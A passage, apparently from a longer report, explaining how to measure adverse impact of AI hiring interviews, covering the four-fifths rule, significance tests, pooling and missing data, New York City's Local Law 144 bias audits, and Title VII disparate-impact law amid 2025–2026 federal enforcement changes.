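If 10 of 20 people pass in one group and 7 of 20 in the other, the ratio of pass rates is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the difference is not statistically significant. By Fisher's test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. One fewer pass in the first group and one more in the second would raise the ratio to 0.89. Small groups often produce low ratios by chance. If everyone has a 50% probability of passing and each group has 20 applicants, the ratio will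 fall below 0.80 about 46% of the time. With 200 applicants in each group, this happens only about 3% of the time.

But a non-significant result doesn't clear the employer either. If the interviewer's true pass rates were 50% for one group and 35% for the other, a z-test on 20 people from each group would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. The agencies gave this weakness as their reason for relying mainly on a rule of thumb.

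If 5,000 of 10,000 candidates in one group pass and 4,700 of 10,000 in another do, the gap is almost certainly real, but the ratio is 0.94, well above 0.80. No significance test can determine whether a gap of three percentage points matters. At the first group's pass rate, 300 more people in the second group would have reached the next round, more than ten times the shortfall in the result with a ratio of 0.72.

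Experts report both measures because the ratio gives the size of a gap and the test shows how easily chance could have produced it. Some combine the two. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) counts a result as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.80 and z is at least 1.96. Only the result with 72 of 200 passing meets that standard. The Guidelines are broader because they can also count a smaller gap if it is statistically significant and matters in practice.

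An employer should report an interval for the ratio because it shows both the size of the difference and the uncertainty. In the small example, the interval runs from 0.33 to 1.47, so the data are consistent with anything from a severe disadvantage for group B to a sizeable advantage.

### Who counts as an applicant

The calculations are easy, but people disagree about which numbers to put into them. Seventy experts looked for common ground in the Center for Corporate Equality's *Technical Advisory Committee Report on Best Practices in Adverse Impact Analyses*, because even professionals in the same organisation often disagreed about how to do these analyses.

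The EEOC and the other agencies define an applicant as someone who has indicated an interest in being considered for a job. Anyone who withdraws voluntarily, at any stage, is left out of the adverse impact calculation. But if an employer's requirements discourage one group more than others, the employer may have to justify those requirements, so it should keep records of the people who withdrew.

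Whether an employer calculates the impact ratio among everyone invited or only among those who finish matters for AI interviews because many applicants drop out when they encounter one. The impact ratio among everyone invited equals the ratio of completion rates multiplied by the ratio of pass rates among those who complete. In Avery and colleagues' experiment with recorded interviews, women completed at about 0.88 times the rate of men. If women who complete an interview also pass at 0.88 times the men's rate, the ratio is 0.88 among people who finished, which is above four-fifths, but 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77 among everyone invited, which is below it.

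Employers should calculate the impact ratio both among people who finish the interview and among everyone invited. The first is more useful for finding faults in the questions and scoring, while the second also reflects how the interview affects people's willingness to apply.

Applicants may leave an interview unfinished without choosing to withdraw. The voice AI in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment had technical failures in 7% of its interviews. If an applicant's call fails or they can't understand the synthetic voice, and the employer never gives them another interview, the employer should count them as an applicant who didn't pass.

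### Which stage to measure

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to Ana's insurer. The AI interviewer passes 500 men and 350 women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.70. Recruiters then hire 50 of those men and 49 of those women. Across the whole process, 5.0% of men and 4.9% of women get jobs, a ratio of 0.98.

Under the Guidelines, federal agencies first look at the whole selection process for a job. If it shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine its parts. They would therefore not examine the AI interviewer, even though it rejected 150 more women than men. But Title VII, as quoted in the Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel's opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), refers to "a particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact. An employer should therefore measure the AI stage separately as well as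 the whole process. It also needs the separate figure to find and fix the fault.

### Pooling several jobs

An employer that adds together applicants for different jobs can hide adverse impact or even reverse its direction. Suppose the insurer uses the same AI interviewer for two jobs:

| Job | Women who pass | Men who pass | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service | 480 of 800 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0.75 |
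| Claims specialist | 30 of 200 (15%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 1.59 |

Women pass at a lower rate than men for each job but at a much higher rate overall, because most women applied for the job with the higher pass rate. Pooling the jobs can also create a gap where no individual job has one, if one group applies mostly for more competitive jobs.

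The Mantel–Haenszel test avoids this by comparing people only within each job before combining the results. If women and men had passed at the same rate within each job, 512 women would have passed for customer service and 38 for claims specialist. Only 480 and 30 did, a total of 40 fewer, which gives a z of about 5.1 against women. The test is especially useful to employers with many jobs and few applicants for each.

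Bommasani and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on online games. With all the applications pooled, the software recommended 58.3% of those from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also pooled the data and found no gap large enough to cause concern.

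When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants at the same rates as the most favoured group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of them. Grouping positions by type of occupation concealed most of the gaps. The software assessed applicants with games rather than interviews, but an interview vendor that publishes a single impact ratio for all its customers could also hide adverse impact in individual positions.

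### Combined groups of race and sex

The agencies' *Questions & Answers* tells employers to compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another, but doesn't require them to compare combinations such as Black women and white men. The reasoning is that a neutral, objective procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have an adverse impact on groups defined by both.

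An AI interview can satisfy the four-fifths rule for race and sex separately but fail it for Black women. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups are interviewed, and 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women pass. The pass rate is 55% for white applicants and 50% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91. The rates for men and women are also 55% and 50%. But Black women pass at 40%, compared with 60% for the highest-scoring groups, a ratio of 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Employers have some reason to look for such patterns in AI scoring, because An and colleagues found several models that scored women's names higher but Black men's names lower.

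Using more groups also makes each group smaller, so the highest pass rate may come from a few people and be due to chance. If five of six applicants from one group pass and that is the highest rate, every other group's rate is compared with 83%. The Guidelines reduce this problem by requiring the calculations only for groups above a minimum size, broadly 2% of the local labour force or of the applicants. Very small groups can still qualify, since 2% of 400 applicants is eight people. An employer can use the highest rate among reasonably large groups as its benchmark and publish the counts for the rest.

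### Missing demographic data

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues left those people out rather than guess their race.

Leaving out applicants who don't state their race is safe only if they fare much like those who do. Suppose 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants pass, a ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants don't state their race. If 50 of them are Black, of whom 10 pass, and 50 are white, of whom 20 pass, the true totals are 55 of 150 and 70 of 150. The ratio is then 0.79, below the four-fifths threshold.

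An employer can repeat the calculation with different assumptions about the people who didn't answer to see whether its conclusion changes. It can also get more answers by using a voluntary form, separate from the interview, and explaining why it wants the information. The AI interviewer shouldn't ask for this information, and neither it nor the scoring program should have access to the form. The employer can also estimate race from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates can shrink or distort the measured gap between groups.

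Under the Guidelines, the EEOC and other agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer doesn't keep this data and a group is under-represented in its workforce. The government is losing interest in such data, however. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports a plan to end the annual workforce reports that tens of thousands of private employers have to submit. Those reports cover employees, so they couldn't have shown whom an AI interviewer rejected.

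### Repeated checks

If there is no real difference between groups, an employer that keeps testing its data will eventually get a false alarm. If it runs a z-test ten times at equal intervals as applications accumulate, the chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5% level is about 19%. If it tests each month's applicants separately, the chance over a year is 46%.

The employer can decide in advance when it will test and use a stricter threshold. For ten equally spaced checks on accumulating data, a z threshold of about 2.56 instead of 1.96 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%. The employer shouldn't wait for a result to cross that threshold before reading transcripts, because a worrying trend is worth investigating even if it may turn out to be luck.

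Testing many jobs raises the same difficulty. Before correction, 17.6% of the positions that Bommasani and colleagues tested showed adverse impact against Black applicants. That share fell to 10.6% after they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to limit false alarms to 5% of the positions identified. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, so most of those apparent problems could have been due to chance. The researchers note that the uncorrected figures may matter in practice, because an enforcement agency can choose to investigate the positions that look worst.

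### Is the four-fifths rule arbitrary?

Critics object that the rule's result depends heavily on the overall pass rate. If 98% of one group and 96% of another pass, the ratio is 0.98. If 4% and 2% pass, the gap is still two percentage points, but the ratio is 0.50. The result also depends on whether passes or failures are compared. At pass rates of 98% and 96%, the second group is twice as likely to fail.

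This problem was central to a case about drug tests on hair samples from Boston police officers. Black officers' pass rate was at least 97% of white officers', according to Califano and Kappelman (2012), and the trial judge refused to consider failure rates because the rule concerns selection. In 2014 the First Circuit appeals court held that the officers had nevertheless shown a disparate impact. The court pointed out, as Courthouse News reported, that a force with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers could dismiss 90 Black officers and no white ones without breaching the rule, because 82% of the Black officers would remain.

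The court also declined to require any other proof that the gap mattered in practice. According to Maatman and Riley (2014), one of its reasons was that small gaps usually need large samples to reach significance, so the significance test would keep most trivial cases out of court. This reason is weaker for AI interviewers, because they can interview enough people for small gaps to be significant. With pass rates near 50%, a gap of only 1.4 percentage points is significant when each group has 10,000 people, compared with about 10 points when each has 200.

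*The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* (Stenger, 2015) argued for considering practical significance in these cases. The four-fifths rule is a crude way to do this. Two employers with the same pass rates get the same ratio whether they interview 400 people or 40,000, whereas z rises with the number of applicants. The 80% line and the 5% significance level are both arbitrary. The agencies chose the 80% rule partly because it was easy to use and would focus their attention on serious gaps.

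Software developers' use of the rule is harder to defend. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) turned it into a formal measure for algorithms, without a significance test. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still called it the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects that developers have mistaken one rough indicator for the whole legal concept. The agencies that issued the rule wrote that they didn't intend it as a legal definition.

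A developer can also raise the ratio without making the scores any fairer by lowering the cut-off, because the same gap in average scores gives a higher ratio when more people pass. An employer could therefore meet the four-fifths rule at the AI stage by passing more people and leaving recruiters to reject them later. To check whether the scores themselves have changed, the employer should compare the groups' average scores and calculate the ratio at several cut-offs.

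## New York City's bias audits

Employers in New York City that use certain automated hiring tools have to publish impact ratios for them every year. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, created this requirement, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software.

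The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendors that build the tools. They also apply to remote jobs associated mainly with an office in the city. Most employers license their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see how it works internally or what data its developer trained it on.

### Which AI interviewers need an audit

The law applies to a tool only if it issues "simplified output". The statute, as quoted by Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, gives a score, a classification and a recommendation as examples. The employer must also use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under DCWP's rules, an employer does so if it:

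- relies on the output alone,
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose Ana's insurer is in New York and uses software to score her recorded answers to fixed questions. If the insurer rejects everyone below a cut-off, it relies on the score alone and needs an audit. If a recruiter considers the score but gives at least as much weight to Ana's work history, the insurer doesn't need one.

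An AI that only asks questions, while people judge the answers, probably falls outside the law because it produces a conversation, not a score. The city's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, also exclude the output of tools that only transcribe interviews. A model that gave hints to men but not to women could therefore interview thousands of New Yorkers without needing a bias audit.

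Whether the law applies is less clear if the AI can end an interview early. The voice AI in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment sometimes did so when an applicant didn't meet a requirement. A New York employer that let its AI do this would arguably be relying on a classification, eligible or ineligible, to reject people. A written summary that ends with a recommendation could also bring the tool under the law.

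If the AI both asks the questions and scores the answers, the test is the same as for recorded interviews. In Aka and colleagues' experiment, recruiters concentrated on the few applicants the software had passed. An employer whose recruiters did this could hardly argue that another factor carried more weight than the software's result, but an outsider would have no way to check.

Even an honest employer may struggle to tell which criterion weighs most. Suppose the insurer's formula gives 60% of the weight to a recruiter's rating of the résumé and 40% to the AI's interview score, both out of 10. If recruiters rate nearly every résumé 7 or 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while interview scores have a standard deviation of 2, the interview contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points of variation to the total and the résumé only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The AI's score then largely determines the ranking,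 even though the résumé has the larger weight in the formula. The rules don't specify whether a criterion's weight means its percentage in the formula or its effect on the ranking.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, advises in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* that a company can properly treat itself as outside the law if human managers play the predominant role. Two companies could therefore use the same AI interviewer in almost the same way, and only one would have to publish an audit.

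### What the auditor calculates

The employer must hire an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company or in the result. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) suggests that future rules should prevent this "opinion shopping".

If a tool sorts applicants into categories such as "advance" and "reject", the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If a tool scores applicants, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and then each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above that median. The group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

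The auditor does this for each sex, each racial or ethnic category that employers use in federal workforce reports, and each combination of the two. The federal agencies don't require the combinations, but comparing them should reveal whether a tool disadvantages only Black women, for example.

The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the remaining groups can still be tiny. In a sample table from the city's rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 applicants in one Native American or Alaska Native group, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would raise it to about 0.90. The rules don't require a significance test or a confidence interval, so the published figures don't show how sensitive a ratio is to a single selection.

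Auditors normally use historical data, meaning the tool's results for real applicants. Employers with the same vendor can pool their data, even across different jobs. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, which the rules define as any data that isn't historical.

Cen and Alur (2024) write in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the employer can also leave out part of the historical data, such as a particular period, as long as it discloses this. An employer might reasonably drop the months before a speech-recognition fault was repaired, but its disclosure could read the same as one from an employer that unreasonably dropped the months with the worst ratios.

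### Publication, notice and penalties

The employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the employment section of its website. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the summary to give the number of applicants in each category and, for tools that score, the scoring rates. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. If the audit is more than a year old, the employer must stop using the tool until it has a new audit.

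Employers must tell applicants about the tool, and the qualifications and characteristics it assesses, at least ten business days before using it on them. During the consultation on the rules, the hospital group NYU Langone Health objected that this wait would prolong staff shortages. Its comment, on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, cited 368,536 applications in one year for 12,796 posts. But an employer can give the notice in the job advertisement, so if the insurer's advertisement has been up for two weeks, its AI can interview Ana on the evening she applies.

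The notice must also explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. As Wright and colleagues point out, the employer doesn't have to grant the request unless another law requires it to, as disability law may. Lawyers who call this a right to opt out are therefore overstating it. An applicant who simply distrusts the software may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $547,500. The statute doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant. If each of 1,000 applicants counted separately, a single day could cost $1.5 million.

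Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although it could face a claim under other discrimination laws.

### What the scoring rate can hide

The median is a convenient dividing line because auditors can use it even when employers set different cut-offs or none at all. But few employers with thousands of applicants advance half of them. If an employer advances a smaller share, the published ratio can make a tool look much fairer than it is in practice.

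Suppose two groups of equal size take an AI interview. Both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but group B's average is 0.25 standard deviations below group A's. These are the ratios at different cut-offs:

| Who advances | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top half (the scoring rate) | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |
| Top quarter | 28.9% | 21.0% | 0.73 |
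| Top 10% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |
| Top 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.51 |

An employer that advanced the top 10% would publish a ratio of 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold, even though the ratio for its actual decisions would be 0.64. If the employer instead rejected only the bottom quarter, the actual ratio would be about 0.90, higher than the published one.

The scoring rate can miss a problem if the groups' scores are spread differently. Suppose poor transcripts pull one group's scores towards the middle because the software can't distinguish that group's excellent answers from its average ones. If the two groups have the same median but this group's standard deviation is 0.8 times the other's, the published ratio is 1.00, while the ratio among the top 10% is about 0.60.

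Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores. An employer could start by adding the ratio at the cut-off it uses. An auditor who has the scores could calculate this in a few minutes.

### What published audits contain

Because the city keeps no public collection of audits, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

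About 75% of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. Some of the test data was worthless as evidence. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, every group had the same selection rate.

Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, more applicants had missing data than had complete data. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all x people with missing data belonged to it:

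selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The sample table in the city's rules shows how wide this range can be. In one group of Black applicants, the tool selects 75 of 164, an impact ratio of 0.88. Another 250 people are missing from the table because their sex or race is unknown. If all 250 belonged to this group and the tool rejected them, the group's selection rate would be 75/414, or 18%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 325/414, or 79%. The highest rate in the table is about 52%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.50.

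Across the published audits, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the applicants whose details were missing came from one group. The figure was 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else. Even the lower figure is high enough that a ratio slightly above 0.8 is little reassurance if many applicants' details are missing.

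Published audits of interview software are hard to connect to any one employer's interviews. JetBlue, Citizens bank, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, which sells recorded interviews and other assessments. Many of the figures were identical, and Gerchick and colleagues think the reports probably drew on the same underlying analyses. The rules on pooling data can allow this. But someone applying to a Burlington shop can't tell how many people in the audit applied to Burlington, or whether the tool works as well for shop staff as for Pfizer's applicants. One of Burlington's reports gave results at several cut-offs, which is more useful than giving them at the median alone.

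Employers that share an audit are supposed to contribute their own data, according to Wright and colleagues, but Gerchick and colleagues warn that an employer's share of the pooled data could in theory be very small or zero. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job for 62% of the audits. For 86%, they couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires the employer to disclose. They also couldn't tell whether tools had changed between the 2023 and 2024 audits. This is a serious gap for an AI interviewer, because its model or prompt may have changed between audits.

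Some employers and vendors describe an audit as if it had proved the tool fair. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

### What an audit leaves out

A bias audit doesn't examine whether the interviewer followed its protocol. In the invented paired test of the insurer's interviewer, candidates with women's names got fewer follow-up questions and therefore slightly lower scores. If the insurer interviewed equal numbers of equally good men and women, its audit would report an impact ratio of about 0.84 for women. That ratio is fairly ordinary, and nothing in the audit would connect it to the missing follow-ups. The interviewer that asked only women about childcare would get a ratio of 1.00.

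The audit also does not require evidence of validity. A program that gave every applicant a random score would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large sample but would be useless for choosing staff. An employer could therefore improve its published results by switching to a less valid interview.

The required categories cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability or age. An audit would count D.K., the deaf Pawnee woman who complained about Intuit's interview, as a woman and as a Native American, but would not record her deafness. The auditor could also drop the Native American category if it made up less than 2% of the sample. In the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, employers left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

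The scoring rate also leaves out everyone who abandons the interview.

The rules set only a minimum, so an employer can add any of this information, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit stopped at the required categories. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the auditing company Eticas, list the law's data requirements, coverage of demographic groups and impact ratios among the matters that need attention.

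For an AI interviewer, the most useful additions would be the adherence measures from its transcripts, such as coverage and the off-bank rate, and a comparison of the follow-up questions asked of different groups.

### How many employers publish one

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits as if they were looking for jobs. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. The researchers confirmed 18 posted audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

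The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no automated tool, may use one with too little influence on its decisions to be covered by the law, or may be ignoring its duties. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, so the law may have changed some employers' behaviour without producing an audit.

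A later search by Gerchick and colleagues had a similar result, finding audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of the Fortune 500 used applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated screening.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample (2.3%) were below 0.8. This conflicts less with Gerchick and colleagues' 53% than it seems, because a full audit contains up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one such ratio.

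Both sets of results probably make the tools look fairer than they are, because employers have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant sue, and a lawsuit could cost more than the city's penalty. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

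### The Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the findings. DCWP had checked 32 companies and identified one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

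Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits, including the HireVue ones. The violations were not proven, and a single company may account for several. The 32 companies were not a cross-section of employers, because DCWP took them from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. The review therefore can't show how many employers should have published an audit but didn't.

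DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. This was unlikely to work well, since applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by phoning the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The agency had a written workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither when judging potential violations. The law also allows it to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, but the agency rarely did so.

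In its reply, DCWP cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because the agency had seldom looked for it. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration would be especially useful with an AI interviewer, because an inspector could act as a candidate and see what it asks.

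DCWP declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it might review some.

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the city agency in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. Most of the priorities it describes are consumer issues, such as personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, but the alert also advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In an autumn speech, Levine stressed the enforcement of existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation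 and protections* (2026).

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. A study of applicants would need the records of people employers rejected, including those interviewed by tools that the employers consider outside Local Law 144. The 17 potential violations would be an obvious place for the larger agency to start, because the Comptroller's staff have already done the first round of work.

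## What federal law asks when an interview shows adverse impact

New York City's audit law sets no minimum impact ratio, but under Title VII a low ratio could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit unless the employer can justify the interview. The federal government stopped pursuing these cases in 2025 and now argues that employers should rarely lose them. But Congress hasn't changed the statute, and applicants can still sue.

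### The three steps of a claim

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read Title VII as covering the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

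Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Two years earlier, in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, the Court had made workers prove that an employer's business justification was inadequate. The Act put the burden of proving the justification back on employers. A claim now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
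2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparate impact.

Suppose 300 of 600 white applicants and 72 of 200 Black applicants pass the AI interview at Ana's insurer. The impact ratio is 0.72, and a gap this large would very rarely occur by chance, so a rejected Black applicant has good evidence for the first step. The insurer couldn't defend itself by showing that recruiters later evened out the numbers, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result doesn't excuse an unjustified barrier at an earlier stage.

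The applicant also has to identify what caused the gap, which could be the questions, the speech recognition or the scoring. But if the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the statute lets a court treat the whole process as one practice. An insurer that keeps recordings, transcripts and scores for each question can usually separate these elements. If a single model handles the questions, speech recognition and scoring, and the insurer keeps only the final number, separating them may be impossible, so poor records don't necessarily protect an employer.

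At the second step, the insurer needs evidence of validity. A job analysis can support the question about angry customers, but the insurer also has to defend the scores, because they determined who passed. If the scoring program rewards polished speech but the job is done by written chat, the job analysis won't help much.

The third step matters more for AI than for older hiring methods because a vendor can easily produce alternatives by changing a prompt or model. Suppose the insurer's vendor has two scoring prompts. Scores from both correlate at .32 with job performance, but the impact ratio is 0.72 with the first and 0.88 with the second. The second prompt looks like the better choice, although the applicant would have to show that it works as well as the first.

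If both prompts score the same interviews and the two sets of scores correlate at .85, an employer with performance data on 300 hires could estimate the difference in validity to within about ±.06. With a separate group of 300 hires for each prompt, the margin would be about ±.14. Scoring the same interviews twice is a much better test, but it requires saved transcripts.

An applicant who wins can get back pay and legal fees, and the court can order the employer to change the interview. Title VII allows damages for distress and punitive damages only if the discrimination was intentional. One person's back pay from an entry-level job may not justify the cost of statistical experts, so applicants are more likely to bring these claims as a group.

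### The EEOC's guidance on AI

The EEOC, which enforces Title VII against private employers, applied these rules to AI in two documents. The first, in 2022, concerned disability. As Mayer Brown (2023) describes it, an employer could break the law if its use of AI led it to mishandle an accommodation request, or screened out people with disabilities who could do the job with an accommodation.

The second document, the EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), covered adverse impact under Title VII. It treated software as a selection procedure whenever an employer used it to make or inform a hiring decision. Its examples included chatbots that ask candidates about their qualifications and reject those who don't meet set requirements. An AI interviewer that ends a conversation because the applicant lives too far away would fit that description, even if it never produces a score.

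The EEOC also warned that employers are in many cases responsible for a vendor's tool. If the vendor says its interviewer has no adverse impact and is wrong, the employer could still be liable. The agency suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had tested for adverse impact and whether they had relied on the four-fifths rule or on statistical significance, which courts often use. It called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and said meeting it might not be enough to show a procedure was lawful.

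The 2023 document also went further than the agencies' older advice. It counted adverse impact on combined groups, such as Asian women, and said that an employer might be liable if it considered a less discriminatory algorithm during development but didn't adopt it. By that reasoning, a vendor's file of rejected prompts could become evidence at the third step.

The EEOC removed both documents from its website in early 2025, after the change of administration. Employers now have less official explanation, but their legal duties stayed the same. The 2023 document had no legal force of its own and said it applied existing principles.

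### How federal enforcement stopped

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact from their enforcement work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

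The EEOC also closed pending charges based on disparate impact. A charge is the complaint that an applicant must file with the agency before suing under Title VII. When the EEOC closes a charge, it normally sends a notice that gives the applicant 90 days to sue. The applicant can then sue, but without the EEOC's free investigation. A rejected applicant knows only their own result, while the EEOC could demand records about everyone who had the same interview.

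On June 4, 2026, the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that formally puts disparate treatment ahead of disparate impact, National Law Review reported. Five days later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, were unconstitutional. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had requested the opinion in February. The Justice Department said the opinion would help implement the executive order.

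The government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its federal hiring regulations. Federal agencies must still use job-related procedures based on a sound job analysis. The rule took effect on July 31 and changes little in practice for private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. In late October, the EEOC also rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records.

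The EEOC will probably rescind the Uniform Guidelines next. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) says the agency's plans for the year projected a final rule rescinding them in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360 reported that by October the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review. There was no sign by early December that it had issued the rule. A separate proposal would end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements, but the EEOC must first invite public comments on it.

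The EEOC says its rescission wouldn't change how other agencies apply the Guidelines. Three other agencies adopted them in 1978, but the Justice Department now considers them unconstitutional and OPM, which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, has removed them from its regulations, leaving only the Labor Department.

Without the Guidelines, employers would also lose a recognised method for proving that a selection procedure is job-related, as National Law Review points out. They would still have to prove it in court, but with less certainty about what evidence a judge would accept. Courts may well keep using the same principles, which come from decades of research and case law as well as from the agencies.

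### Does liability lead to race-based decisions?

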